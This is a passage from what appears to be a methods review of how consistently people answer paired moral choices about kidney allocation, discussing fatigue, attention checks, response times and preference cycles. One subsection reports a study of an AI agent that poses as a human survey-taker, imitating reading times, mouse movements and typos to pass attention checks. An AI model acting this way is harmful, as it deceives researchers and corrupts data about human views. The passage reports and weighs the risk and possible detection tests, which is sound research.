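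The narrowing in the two groups with stable answers is harder to explain as random error. But suppose that by the fourth session, waiting time no longer affects someone's choices. She may have concluded that it shouldn't count, or she may have stopped reading that line. Her choices and the fitted model would be the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell reflection from inattention by analysing her choices alone. Keswani and colleagues accept this, suggesting that the narrowing could reflect either fatigue or better-formed preferences, and they recommend asking people for their reasons.

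People who completed all five sessions also reported how much each feature had influenced them. Those with stable answers relied on few features but tended to say that more had mattered, which counts slightly against the idea that they had consciously ruled the other features out. But the evidence is thin, because the difference between groups was borderline (p = .05) and two other comparisons of stated and fitted priorities found no significant difference.

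The time between sessions can also help distinguish changes of view from noise around a fixed preference, because only changes of view should make answers differ more as the gap grows. The drift mentioned earlier (−0.12) was in that direction, but weak.

In the group of 153, predictions also got worse as people answered more questions after the session used for training. This was significant for three of the four training sessions, including the fourth, which left only the fifth for testing. In that case errors increased within a single session of about 22 minutes, which looks more like growing noise than a change of moral view.

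The three-wave study of sacrificial dilemmas tested more directly whether people change their verdicts for reasons. The researchers expected such changes to last, but people who crossed the scale's midpoint from the first wave to the second had about five times the odds of crossing it again from the second to the third. We would expect this from near-ties, since someone close to the midpoint can easily cross it in either direction.

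The same team tested whether the changes came from people becoming more confident. Greater confidence should have made their second ratings more extreme, but only 45% of the changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint did so. Scores for open-minded thinking did not predict who would reverse. A liking for effortful thought and a tendency to reflect before answering had only small effects, in opposite directions.

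When asked, 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them outside the study had changed their mind about at least one. These participants made about 19% of the reversals between the first two waves. Some of their reversals may have been unrelated to the change they reported, but the question also didn't cover people who changed their minds while taking the survey.

The kidney interviews show that this can happen. Keswani and colleagues describe two people who, when asked for their reasons, changed their view of whether dependents matter. A third had said that working hours shouldn't count, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life, as Nadia does in the example above. But the interviewer was prompting people to explain themselves, so changes like these may be less common in an ordinary pairwise survey that only records clicks.

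### Averaging answers, or doubting the preference

Some researchers treat instability as error that averaging can remove. If Thurstone's model is right, each person has fixed values, and repeated answers will eventually reveal which patient they prefer. Averaging works well when the preference is fairly clear, but poorly for near-ties. If someone picks A 85% of the time, the majority of three answers will favour A about 94% of the time. If they pick A 57% of the time, the majority of three will favour A only 60% of the time, and even the majority of 101 will do so only about 92% of the time.

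Others think people often form their preferences while answering, so there may be no settled preference for their answers to deviate from. Averaging would then mix Nadia's early answers with her later, more considered ones, and would give Daniel a ranking he doesn't have.

People gave the same answer to easy pairs about 99% of the time over two weeks, which would be very surprising if they had no settled preferences about kidney patients at all. But this stability doesn't show that they have settled preferences on hard pairs. Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients affected still care about the outcome even if the person choosing is indifferent.

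Near-ties explain the evidence on close pairs better than constant slips or lasting changes of mind do, but that evidence doesn't distinguish people like Grace from people like Daniel. Researchers could tell them apart by improving one patient in small steps and seeing how quickly each person's answers settle. The repeated answers from the kidney surveys should already let researchers look for people like Nadia by checking whether reversed answers stay reversed.

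## Fatigue and learning over many choices

By the fiftieth kidney choice in a session, a respondent has had a lot of practice but may also be tired. Preference learning is a rise in the reliability of answers as a person gains practice with the choices, and it should lower the scale in Thurstone's model. Fatigue is a fall in the care or reliability of answers caused by the number of items already answered, and it usually raises the scale.

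Suppose Grace, whose scale is 4 points, sees a pair of patients she values 5 points apart. She'll reverse her answer about 31% of the time. That rate drops to 7% if practice halves her scale and rises to 44% if fatigue doubles it.

We can't tell from response times alone whether people are learning or getting tired. They answer faster once they know where to look and what matters to them, but also when they are tired and skip lines. Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods*, found that people answered both faster and more consistently as a long series of choices went on. Without the consistency data, the faster answers could have been mistaken for carelessness.

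### 155 choices about goods and money

The strongest evidence for learning comes from a survey about goods rather than morals. In *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*, Peterson and Brown (1998) asked students at Colorado State University which of two things they would rather have at no cost. The options were four private goods (such as a restaurant meal), six public goods (such as a wildlife refuge or a bigger campus car park), and 11 sums of money from $1 to $700. Each student compared every good with every other good and with every sum, making 155 choices in random order.

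To find inconsistent choices, Peterson and Brown ranked each student's options by how many comparisons they had won, then flagged the choices that went against the ranking. Kingsley (2006), in *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments*, reanalysed the answers of 327 students. The method flagged 3,688 of their 50,685 choices, or about 7%. (In simulations, roughly 72% of flagged choices were real errors.)

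The share of choices that were flagged fell as the survey went on, for both public and private goods. Kingsley's regression implies that the chance of a flag fell from about 7% at the start to about 4% at the end for a choice that involved no public good and whose options were five wins apart in the student's ranking.

Kingsley also modelled the scale directly:

scale at choice j = λ + β/j.

Here λ is the level at which the scale settles, and β is the extra noise at the first choice. Half of that extra noise is gone by the second choice and 90% by the tenth. A positive β means learning, and a negative β means fatigue. The scale is measured in dollars because many of the choices involved money.

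| | λ | β | Scale at choice 1 | Scale at choice 10 | Scale at choice 155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 370 | 334 | $704 | $403 | $372 |
| Private goods | 203 | 305 | $508 | $234 | $205 |

The effect on answers is smaller than you might expect from these numbers. If a public good is worth $100 more than the money on offer, the model predicts that 56% of students will pick the good at the first choice, 60% at the tenth and 61% at the last. The dollar figures are so large partly because Kingsley assumed that every student placed the same value on a given good, so the scale includes disagreement between students as well as noise within each one. That disagreement shouldn't depend on position in the survey, so the fall in the scale is better evidence about noise within each student than its level is.

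However, the shape of the curve is largely an assumption. Whatever values λ and β take, 91% of the change happens by the tenth choice, and after that the scale can only level off. If students had begun to tire after the hundredth choice, the formula couldn't have shown it, and λ would have come out slightly higher. Kingsley chose this shape after comparing the scale across subsets of the data. He reports that two methods pointed to a fall that levels off, but he gives no figures for the subsets. His regression on flagged choices assumes a steady trend across all 155, so it couldn't have revealed a late upturn either.

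Kingsley interprets the fall as noise shrinking around fixed values. In a later version of the analysis, *Preference uncertainty, preference learning, and paired comparison experiments* (2010), Kingsley and Brown suggested that people may give better-founded values after some practice. But a student who changed her mind about the wildlife refuge after 30 choices would produce a similar fall. Her 125 later choices would dominate the ranking, and the method would flag the earlier ones that conflicted with it.

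It's also unclear how much of this learning carries over to a moral survey. Each good came up 20 times, 11 of them against a sum of money. A student who decided that the refuge was worth about $300 to her could use that figure for the rest of the survey. Thurstone's students, who saw each offence 18 times, could likewise have settled on a rough rank for it. In the kidney surveys, by contrast, nearly every patient is new, so people can only get better at weighing the features.

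### Surveys in which people got worse

Much of the worry about fatigue comes from a far shorter survey, in which 234 people in the Netherlands chose between train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of transfers and comfort. Bradley and Daly analysed these choices in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis* (1992), and their 1994 journal article on this work became the standard reference on fatigue.

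Transport researchers define scale the other way up, so a higher scale factor means less noise. The last column of the table converts the published factors into noise relative to the second choice. (The first choice was a warm-up with an obvious answer.)

| Position in the survey | Published scale factor | Noise relative to choice 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
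| 8 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 14 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 15 or later | 0.24 | 4.1 |

Bradley and Daly concluded that fatigue began around the fifth choice and became much stronger around the twelfth, and they advised researchers to stop at about ten choices. To check that their method hadn't created the trend, they simulated answers with constant noise, and the trend disappeared.

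But the way the survey picked its pairs may explain part of the result. Nine train services make 36 pairs. A program showed them in random order until it could infer the person's full ranking, which took about 13 choices on average. It could hardly have finished that quickly without skipping pairs whose answers it could already infer. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, there is no need to ask about A and C, the pair with the widest gap. The pairs left for the end would then tend to be close calls for that person.

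Bradley and Daly's model gave everyone the same weights, so if a pair was close for one person and easy for another, the resulting unpredictable answers would have counted as noise. Their simulation couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated respondents all had the same weights too. The last few positions also include only people whose rankings were still incomplete. A fourfold rise in noise within 15 choices is probably too large to blame on tiredness, though the travellers may still have been tired.

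Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and Fatigue During Choice Experiments*, provide evidence that doesn't depend on such a program. They asked people, some by mail and some online, to choose between high-speed Internet services. The mail respondents stayed equally consistent throughout, but the quality of the online respondents' answers declined. Perhaps mail respondents put the form down when they got bored and came back to it later, or perhaps different sorts of people answer by mail. The online result is more relevant here because the kidney surveys recruited people through online platforms.

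### How many choices people can manage

Twenty years after the train study, Daly and two colleagues reanalysed five transport surveys in *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012). The surveys had about 7,200 respondents in total and between 8 and 16 choices per person. All five randomised the order of the choices, which the team suspected many earlier studies of fatigue had not done. If everyone gets the same order and the hard choices come last, the effects of difficulty will look like fatigue.

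The team estimated the noise separately at each position in the sequence of choices. It varied somewhat but did not rise steadily in any of the surveys. In one sample of 1,110 people choosing between toll lanes and ordinary lanes in Atlanta, the noise fell, especially after the fourth choice.

Earlier studies had found many different patterns. Hess and colleagues describe several in which noise fell and then rose, with the rise starting after six choices in one survey and after nine in another. In a 16-choice survey by Bateman and colleagues, the last answer was the most reliable. Brazell and Louviere (1996) gave people 96 choices, by far the longest series in the review, and suggested that noise fell up to a point and then rose.

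Political scientists have tested longer surveys than most transport researchers use. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between profiles, such as two candidates for office, that each list several attributes. For *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* (2018), Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues gave people on two online platforms up to 30 such choices. Satisficing, which means taking shortcuts that produce an acceptable answer with less effort, increased only slightly. The team's later paper, *Beyond the breaking point?* (2021), varied the number of attributes in each profile instead of the number of choices. Its results are useful for deciding whether to describe a patient by four features or eight, but not for working out when people tire.

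So ten choices looks too strict a limit, and 30 seems manageable for most online respondents. But a kidney session has 60 choices, and a full design with 20 options has 190. The little evidence at those lengths doesn't settle whether people tire late on. Brazell and Louviere suggest that they do, while the formula fitted to Peterson and Brown's data couldn't have shown it. Averages may also hide fatigue or learning, because the overall trend can be flat if half the respondents are learning while the other half are tiring.

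Moral surveys could help fill this gap, but the published ones don't appear to report reliability by item position. Neither kidney team reports it. The nearest evidence is the rise in prediction errors during the fifth session of the larger survey, described in the previous section. That rise is consistent with fatigue, but it doesn't directly measure reversals, and it comes from the participants whose answers were noisiest to begin with.

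### When tired people look consistent

So far this section has treated fatigue as something that adds noise. It can also remove it.

Grace normally weighs years gained against waiting time, and on the near-tie in the previous section she reversed her answer about half the time. Suppose that after 40 choices she's tired and looks only at years gained. She now always picks the patient who would gain more years, so her reversal rate on this pair drops to zero. Her choices are also perfectly transitive, because she is ranking all patients on a single scale, as long as she has a fixed way to rank patients who tie. A researcher who measured her reliability would mistake her fatigue for learning.

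The same thing would happen to Ruth, whose preferences were circular because she decided by waiting time whenever the gap in years was small. If she got bored and stopped reading the waiting times, her answers would no longer show that her preferences had ever been circular.

One of the surveys that Hess and colleagues reanalysed contains an example of consistency without much thought, although it comes from the start of the survey. Danish travellers chose between two trips that differed in time and cost. On the first choice, non-commuters picked the left-hand option so often that travel time had no significant effect on their answers. The estimated noise was unusually low for that choice, because people who keep picking the left-hand option are easy to predict. The estimate rose sharply on the second choice, when the habit weakened.

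To detect this kind of simplification, researchers have to check whether the relative weights of the features change, as well as whether the noise does. Bradley and Daly did so and found little sign of it. Their estimate of what people would pay to save an hour stayed between 11 and 12 guilders whether or not they allowed for fatigue. They also let every weight vary with a question's position in the survey and called the improvement in fit insignificant, although a standard test on their figures gives p ≈ .02, so some shift is possible. Hess and colleagues found clearer changes in most of their samples. Several groups became more sensitive to cost or travel time as the survey went on. The team leaned towards learning as the explanation, but noted that fatigue could also make people concentrate on fewer features later in a survey.

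The best moral test case is the narrowing that Keswani and colleagues found in their larger kidney survey. From each session's fitted model, they estimated p, the share of the total importance that fell on each of the eight features, and then calculated

entropy = −Σ p ln p,

which is 0 if a person uses one feature alone and about 2.08 if they use all eight equally. Among the 147 people whose answers and models were both stable, entropy fell from session to session (r = −.23). It also fell among the 49 people with stable answers but unstable models (r = −.19). The 49 also put less and less weight on their second most important feature.

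This narrowing could reflect either fatigue or better-formed preferences. Someone using the answers to build an AI system would want to discount the later sessions if people were tired, but prefer them if people had worked out what they think.

The time between sessions is some evidence against ordinary tiredness. Sessions are about two days apart, so someone tired by 60 choices in one session has usually recovered by the next. If fatigue within a session were the only cause, people should use more features again at the start of each new session. But boredom with the entire study may not wear off in two days, and a person who found a shortcut in one session can reuse it in the next, even when rested. Comparing the first 20 choices of each session with the last 20 of the previous session would show whether people start using the neglected features again.

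The estimated entropy could also fall because people's answers became less noisy, even if they used the same features throughout. When answers are noisy, a model fitted to only 60 of them will give some weight to features that the person ignores, which raises the estimate. Answering more consistently would still be a form of learning, but it wouldn't mean that people had simplified how they choose.

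### Who is still answering at the end

Some apparent changes over a long survey may come from changes in who is answering. In Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, 57% and 35% of recruits answered all 600 items. The last session of the larger survey includes data from only about one in nine of the people who passed the attention checks.

Dropout can look like learning. Suppose a survey starts with 100 people, half of whom reverse 10% of their hard choices and half 30%, for an average of 20%. If 40 people from the first group and 20 from the second remain by the final session, the average falls to just under 17%, although nobody has improved. Dropout could also raise the average, if thoughtful people with busy lives quit and those who click quickly for the money stay.

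The same doubt applies to the narrowing in the larger survey. If people with simple rules find the task less tiring, they may be more likely to come back, which would lower the average number of features used even if no one changed how they decide.

Comparing the same people's early and late answers removes the false trend, but the result applies only to those who stayed, and the people who tire most easily are probably the ones who left. Both kidney teams discarded sessions with a failed attention check, which may have removed some of the sessions where people were most tired, along with those where they were careless. Peterson and Brown's result is much less vulnerable to this kind of selection, because Kingsley's analysis lost only three of the 330 students.

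### Repeating pairs early and late

Researchers could separate most of these effects by repeating some pairs and randomizing where they appear. In a 60-item session, each respondent would see some pairs twice in the first 20 items, some twice in the last 20, and some once in the first 20 and once in the last 20. Because the placement is random, hard pairs would be equally likely to appear early or late.

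Let e₁ be the error rate on a pair early in the session, meaning the probability that an answer goes against the preference the person holds at that time, and let e₂ be the error rate late in the session. If the person's preference doesn't change, the reversal rates should be

- both answers early: 2e₁(1 − e₁)
- both answers late: 2e₂(1 − e₂)
- one early and one late: e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁).

With error rates of 15% early and 5% late, the early–early, late–late and early–late rates are 25.5%, 9.5% and 18.5%. The early–late rate exceeds the average of the other two by only (e₁ − e₂)², which is one percentage point here. If it were 30%, noise couldn't explain the excess, and some people must have changed their minds during the session. A small excess would be weaker evidence of this, since people may recognise a pair more easily after 10 items than after 40.

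This wouldn't need a very large study. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between reversal rates of 20% and 25%, a survey needs about 1,100 repeated pairs early on and as many late. With 404 respondents, three early and three late repeats per person would be roughly enough, or a few more because one person's answers aren't independent.

A lower reversal rate late in the session could still come from either learning or simplification. Researchers could tell these apart by including late pairs in which the two patients tie on the respondent's most important feature. Respondents who still read the other features can choose between these patients consistently, while those who have stopped reading them can only guess. Researchers could also give a random half of respondents a break before the last 20 items. If people dropped features because they were tired, they should start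 using them again after a rest, but people who decided that only years gained should count will have no reason to.

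## Attention checks and response times

Some people who take paid online surveys click at random, and they reverse about half their answers when questions are repeated. Researchers therefore try to remove careless respondents before reporting results, and the rules they use affect how consistent the remaining respondents look.

### What each check can detect

The simplest check is an item with an instructed answer, such as one that tells the respondent to pick the option on the left. With two options, someone who doesn't read it will still pass half the time. The item also looks different from the others, so someone skimming may notice it, follow the instruction, and go back to skimming.

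The kidney surveys had attention checks hidden among the ordinary pairs. In each session, Boerstler and colleagues included two pairs in which one patient would lose years of life by getting the kidney, assuming that anyone paying attention would choose the other patient. In Keswani and colleagues' checks, one patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney.

Pairs like these catch respondents who read nothing but often miss those who read only a little. In both of Keswani and colleagues' checks, the patient who would benefit had also waited longer and could work more hours. A respondent who read only the waiting times would therefore pass both, as would the tired respondent from the previous section who looks only at years gained. Researchers could write a check where the patients differ only in a feature people tend to skip, such as drinks per day. But someone who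 thinks drinking shouldn't count would have no reason to prefer either patient, and could fail the check even after reading carefully.

If a survey lets people decline both options, careful respondents can also fail an attention check. In *Choice certainty and deliberative thinking in discrete choice experiments*, Regier, Sicsic and Watson (2019) asked 812 French women to choose between breast cancer screening programmes. In one pair, one programme was better on three features and equal on the other four, and 83% of the women chose it. But 6.2% of the women declined screening every time, so they failed this check. They made up more than a third of the failures, and many may simply not have wanted screening.

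Repeated pairs can also serve as attention checks, but only if the choice is easy, because careful people often reverse close choices. Someone who reverses an easy one probably wasn't reading.

Speed cut-offs remove answers or people that seem too fast. Regier and colleagues expected their two questionnaires to take at least 15 to 20 minutes, and they labelled anyone who finished in under 10 minutes a "speeder" (17% of one sample and 18% of the other). A cut-off like this can also flag people who read quickly, and it misses anyone who leaves the page open for a while and then clicks at random.

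The speed rules in the kidney studies removed slow answers rather than fast ones. Boerstler and colleagues dropped answers with response times more than three standard deviations from the mean. In Study Two, answers to the repeated pairs took 8.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the lower limit was below zero and the rule could not exclude fast answers. The upper limit was at least about 35 seconds. Keswani and colleagues used two standard deviations, which would also exclude only slow answers if their response times were similarly spread out. Slow answers are somewhat less consistent than fast ones, so these rules may have made people look slightly more stable.

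### How many random clickers get through

Suppose, for illustration, that 8 out of every 100 respondents click at random. Each has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one two-option check and a 1 in 4 chance of passing two. About two of the eight would therefore pass both checks, making up about 2% of the 94 people who remain. Always clicking on the left wouldn't improve their odds, because the kidney surveys randomized which patient appeared on which side.

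The remaining clickers reverse half their answers, so they contribute about one percentage point to the average reversal rate (2% × 50%). If everyone else reverses 20% of their answers to a controversial pair and 1% to an easy pair, the clickers raise the average to only 20.6% for the controversial pair but roughly double it, to 2%, for the easy one.

We can therefore use easy pairs to estimate roughly how many random clickers are left. In Boerstler and colleagues' studies, people reversed 1–2% of their answers to the easy pairs, so random clickers can have given at most 2–4% of the answers. They can account for at most about two percentage points of the 20% reversal rate on controversial pairs. The estimate is harder to make for the larger survey, because even its steadiest pair involved a real trade-off. That pair had a reversal rate of 7–13%. Random clickers could produce this rate on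 their own if they gave as many as a quarter of the answers, but careful people may have reversed their answers too.

Longer studies catch more people who click through without reading, because each session adds two attention checks. Boerstler and colleagues don't report how many sessions they dropped for a failed check. If they applied their minimum of 300 answers (five full sessions) after dropping those sessions, someone who clicked through all ten sessions without reading had an 8% chance of staying in the analysis.

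Keswani and colleagues describe their exclusion rule in two ways. Their main text says they excluded people who failed any attention check, which cut the sample from 1,410 to 1,227. Their appendix says they excluded the sessions in which someone failed a check. Because the analysis covers people with at least three valid sessions, the choice of rule affects how likely it is to include people who clicked at random. If one failure excluded a person, someone who clicked at random through three sessions had a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six checks. If it excluded only the session, someone who clicked at random through all five had about a 1 in 10 chance of having at least three valid sessions.

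The stricter rule also excludes more people who are paying attention. Someone who accidentally fails 1% of checks has about a 10% chance of failing at least one of the ten checks in five sessions. The 183 people Keswani and colleagues excluded may well include some who were paying attention.

### Excluding people for being inconsistent

A researcher might also exclude people who contradict themselves. This may be sensible when estimating how much weight people give to waiting time, but it makes the result partly circular when measuring how consistent people are.

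Suppose everyone in a sample is equally reliable and reverses 20% of controversial choices. A researcher asks each person about five controversial pairs twice and excludes anyone who reverses two or more. This removes 26% of the sample. The people who remain reversed only 11% of their answers, which the researcher reports as the reversal rate. But they were just luckier than the people excluded, and they would reverse 20% of their answers to new controversial pairs.

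In a real sample, some people are more consistent than others, so the people who remained would be somewhat more consistent on new pairs, but 11% would still be too low an estimate of their reversal rate. The researcher could avoid this underestimate by using some pairs to decide whom to exclude and different pairs to measure reversals, though the result would still describe only people selected for being consistent.

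Attention checks cause less trouble because they have a correct answer and aren't part of the measurement. But people who fail them probably also reverse more of their other answers, so excluding them makes the sample look more stable. Neither kidney team reports stability before exclusions, so we don't know how much the exclusions affected it.

Researchers should choose their exclusion rules before they look at the reversal rates, then report the rates both before and after exclusions, along with the number of people, sessions and answers that each rule removed. The exclusions matter little if the rate falls from 20.6% to 20%, but if it falls from 30% to 20%, readers need to know more about the excluded people. Those who reversed half their answers even on easy pairs were probably clicking at random, while those who reversed only their answers on close pairs were probably reading the questions.

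### Reversed answers tend to be slower

Boerstler and colleagues found that excluding the fastest answers to the repeated pairs in Study Two did not make the remaining answers more stable. Stability should have risen if people reversed their answers mainly because they were rushing. Average stability was 93.1% for all answers, 93.0% without those faster than 3 seconds, 92.8% without those faster than 6, and 92.1% without those faster than 9. The differences were not statistically significant.

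People answered the easy pairs faster, so dropping fast answers leaves a harder mix of pairs. If the easy pairs' share of the answers fell from 50% to 43%, that alone would lower average stability to 92.1%. The small fall in stability therefore doesn't show that slower answers to the same pair are less stable.

In the smaller Study One, stability rose from 96.1% to 97.8% when the team dropped answers given in under 6 seconds. But doing so removed about half the answers, and measured stability tends to be higher with fewer answers per person.

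A better test compares answers to the same pair. For each controversial pair in Study Two, Boerstler and colleagues separated the answers that matched a person's more frequent choice from those that went against it.

| Controversial pair | Usual choice: mean (median) seconds | Other choice: mean (median) seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 (6) | 11.4 (8) |
| 2 | 9.1 (6) | 13.7 (8) |
| 3 | 9.1 (6) | 12.4 (8) |

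People took longer, on average, when they went against their usual choice. The reported p < .0001 for each pair overstates the certainty, because the test treats every answer as independent even though many came from the same people. The analysis was also exploratory. Part of the difference may be because slower respondents change their choices more often. Across people and controversial pairs, longer average times were associated with slightly lower stability (a correlation of −0.16), but the correlation was not significant in Study One.

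Keswani and colleagues also found that slower answers tended to be less stable. They rescaled each person's response times so that the fastest answer was 0 and the slowest was 1. In their model, a time of 1 predicted stability about eight percentage points lower than a time of 0, after controlling for how close the two patients' scores were and how many features the person used. Few people's average time on a pair is near 0 or 1, so the usual difference would be smaller.

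Kingsley found the same pattern in choices between goods and money. Slower choices were more likely to conflict with a student's overall ranking, even after he controlled for the gap between the two options in that ranking and the choice's position in the survey. The effect was small. If his times are in seconds, an extra ten seconds raised the chance of a conflict from about 7% to about 8% for a typical choice between private goods. Kingsley suggests that people took longer when they were unsure or nearly indifferent.

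Other results don't fit this pattern so well. Regier and colleagues found no significant relationship between response time and consistency in their screening survey. Among people with unstable answers in the larger kidney survey, the 153 whose fitted models were also unstable answered faster than the 55 whose models were stable. Keswani and colleagues think the faster group may have deliberated less, so carelessness could explain more of their reversals.

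### Why speed cut-offs miss near-ties

Near-ties can explain why reversed answers are slow if people take longer when neither patient seems clearly better. Suppose the gap that Grace perceives between two patients averages 1.7 times her scale in favour of patient A, so that in Thurstone's model she reverses about 20% of her answers. The perceived gap averages 2.0 times her scale when she picks A, but only 0.7 times her scale, in B's favour, when she picks B. Her choices of B therefore feel closer on average, so she would take longer over them.

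The difference grows when researchers combine answers from many people, because some respondents find the same pair easy and add many fast answers that match their usual choice and none that go against it.

Removing fast answers is a poor way to remove reversals, which are answers that go against a person's usual choice. On the three controversial pairs, the median time was 8 seconds for reversals and 6 seconds for other answers. A seven-second cut-off would therefore remove at least half of the answers that matched the usual choice and keep at least half of the reversals. Shorter cut-offs can still be useful for removing people who click at random, but they will leave most reversals in the data.

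Distraction can make answers slow and inconsistent, as near-ties can. A respondent whose phone rings halfway through a pair may take 20 seconds and then misremember which patient had waited longer. The timing results are mainly evidence against the idea that people reverse their answers because they rush.

### Using response times to recover preferences

Response times may also help researchers infer a person's preferences from noisy choices. Suppose Grace picks patient A over patient B on 12 of 20 occasions. If her noise follows Thurstone's normal distribution, A probably has the higher average value for her. But A might usually seem slightly better to her, while B occasionally seems much better because she thinks hard about B's children. B could then have the higher average value even though she picks A more often. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases from her choices alone.

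The economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer use response times to address this problem in *Time Will Tell*. Let g be the gap Grace perceives on one occasion, positive when A seems better and negative when B does. Its average is

average gap = ∫₀^∞ [P(g > x) − P(g < −x)] dx.

The first probability is the chance that A seems better by more than x, and the second is the chance that B does. We can't observe g, but suppose that Grace always answers faster when the gap is larger, whichever patient it favours. Then every x corresponds to a particular response time. If A seems better by more than x, she picks A in less than that time, and the same goes for B.

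We can therefore use her fast answers to tell which option she favours on average, whatever the shape of the noise. Suppose that, for every time limit, she picks A within the limit at least as often as she picks B. Then the expression in brackets is never negative, so her average gap can't favour B. If she also picks A strictly more often over some range of limits, the average gap favours A.

For example, suppose that Grace's answers in under 5 seconds include five for A and one for B, and her answers in under 10 seconds include nine for A and four for B. If A also leads at every other limit, the times support the conclusion that she prefers A. If six of her fastest seven answers are for B, we can't conclude that she prefers A just because she picked A 12 times out of 20. (With only 20 answers, these counts are themselves uncertain.)

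The method assumes that response time depends only on the size of the perceived gap, and in the same way for both patients. This is somewhat less plausible in long surveys, because people speed up as they go and shuffling the features can change how long a pair takes to read. Shortcuts are a bigger problem. Someone who reads only the years gained will answer quickly even when she would find the two patients hard to compare if she read everything, so her response times will make her preferences look stronger than they are. Researchers can adjust for an answer's position in the survey, but they can't easily adjust for a shortcut they don't know about.

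### Answers written by AI

Attention checks work only if inattentive respondents fail them, but AI agents pass them easily. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that takes online surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini. The agent gives itself an age, income and education level, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. Westwood tested it on 20 attention checks, 300 times each, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

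Westwood showed that an AI agent can pass these checks, but not how many agents take surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to people they met in person, to AI agents and to respondents on seven online platforms. Five tests separated people from agents well, but the ordinary attention check did not. The five included checks of typing patterns, instructions in transparent text that only an AI agent would read, and tasks easy for a language model but hard for most people.

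Of the 211 people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. The failure rate was 6.0% on Prolific, where Boerstler and colleagues recruited, and 19.6% on Qualtrics, where Keswani and colleagues did. It reached 41% on one service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Qualtrics figure comes from only 102 respondents, so the true rate could easily be as low as 13% or as high as 28%. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text, and the tests may miss people who write their own answers with a chatbot's help.

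Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's work and its follow-ups overstate it and confuse different risks. One of these five researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research that traced apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money.

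These problems probably push the measured reversal rate in opposite directions, so anyone who wants a human rate needs to know which problem they have. People who can't read the questions answer more or less at random, which raises the rate. AI agents probably lower it. The language models that Dickerson and colleagues tested picked their less frequent answer at most 6% of the time, which implies a reversal rate of no more than about 11%. An agent that remembers its earlier answers, as Westwood's does, may reverse even less.

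Suppose people reverse 20% of their answers to controversial pairs and AI agents reverse 5%. A researcher would measure a reversal rate of 17% if a fifth of the sample were agents, and 14% if two-fifths were. People would look more consistent than they are, and a language model compared with this "human" baseline would be compared partly with other language models.

Boerstler and colleagues published their results in 2024, so agents like Westwood's are unlikely to have affected them. New surveys are at greater risk, and pairwise surveys are particularly hard to protect because respondents only click. The most effective test that Zhang and colleagues found relies on typing, so to use it a researcher would have to add a written question, perhaps asking people to explain one of their choices.

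Response times might also help detect AI agents. People slow down on close calls, whereas Westwood's agent adjusts its reading times to its persona's education level. Taking no longer over close pairs than easy ones could therefore be a warning sign, although a person using a shortcut may show the same pattern, and an agent's designer could add the delay. It would be safer to give some people the same survey in person and check whether their reversal rate matches the online one.

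## How random error produces preference cycles

A triad has eight possible sets of answers, and two of them are cycles. Someone who clicks through a kidney survey at random therefore produces a cycle in a quarter of triads and, by chance, a ranking in the rest.

A respondent can produce more circles than that, but only up to a point. In every triad that isn't circular, one option beats both of the others. An option that wins w of its comparisons is the winner of w(w − 1)/2 such triads, so the number of circles in a full design with n options is

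d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2.

The first term is the total number of triads, and the sum runs over all the options. Circles are most common when the options win about equally often. With ten options and 45 choices, this happens when five options win four times each and the other five win five times each. The sum is then 80, which leaves 40 circles among the 120 triads.

Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, gave the maximum for any number of options: (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. They used it to define a coefficient of consistence,

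ζ = 1 − d / (maximum number of circles),

which is 1 for someone with no circles and 0 for someone with as many as possible.

| Options | Choices | Triads | Most circles possible | Circles expected from guessing | Coefficient at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 14 | 8.75 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 40 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 19 | 171 | 969 | 285 | 242.25 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 330 | 285 | 0.14 |

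Guessers typically score above 0, by an amount that depends on the number of options. We'd expect a coefficient of 0.38 from guessing among seven options, but with 20 options that score would be far better than guessing.

Kendall and Babington Smith also proposed a test of whether a respondent has fewer circles than a guesser would. With ten options, a guesser's count averages 30 with a standard deviation of about 4.7, so someone with fewer than 20 circles probably wasn't guessing. According to Iida, sensory researchers still use the test. It works best when respondents can't declare ties, so it suits forced-choice surveys. But it doesn't help us tell Ruth from Omar, because neither of them is guessing.

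### From errors to circles

Suppose Omar's true ranking is A, B, C. Let e₁ be the probability that he chooses wrongly between A and B, e₂ between B and C, and e₃ between A and C. Suppose also that his errors on different pairs are independent.

There are only two ways for him to produce a circle. He can get the first two pairs right and the third wrong, or the first two wrong and the third right. Every other combination of slips produces a ranking, though usually not his own. So

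P(circle) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃ + e₁e₂(1 − e₃).

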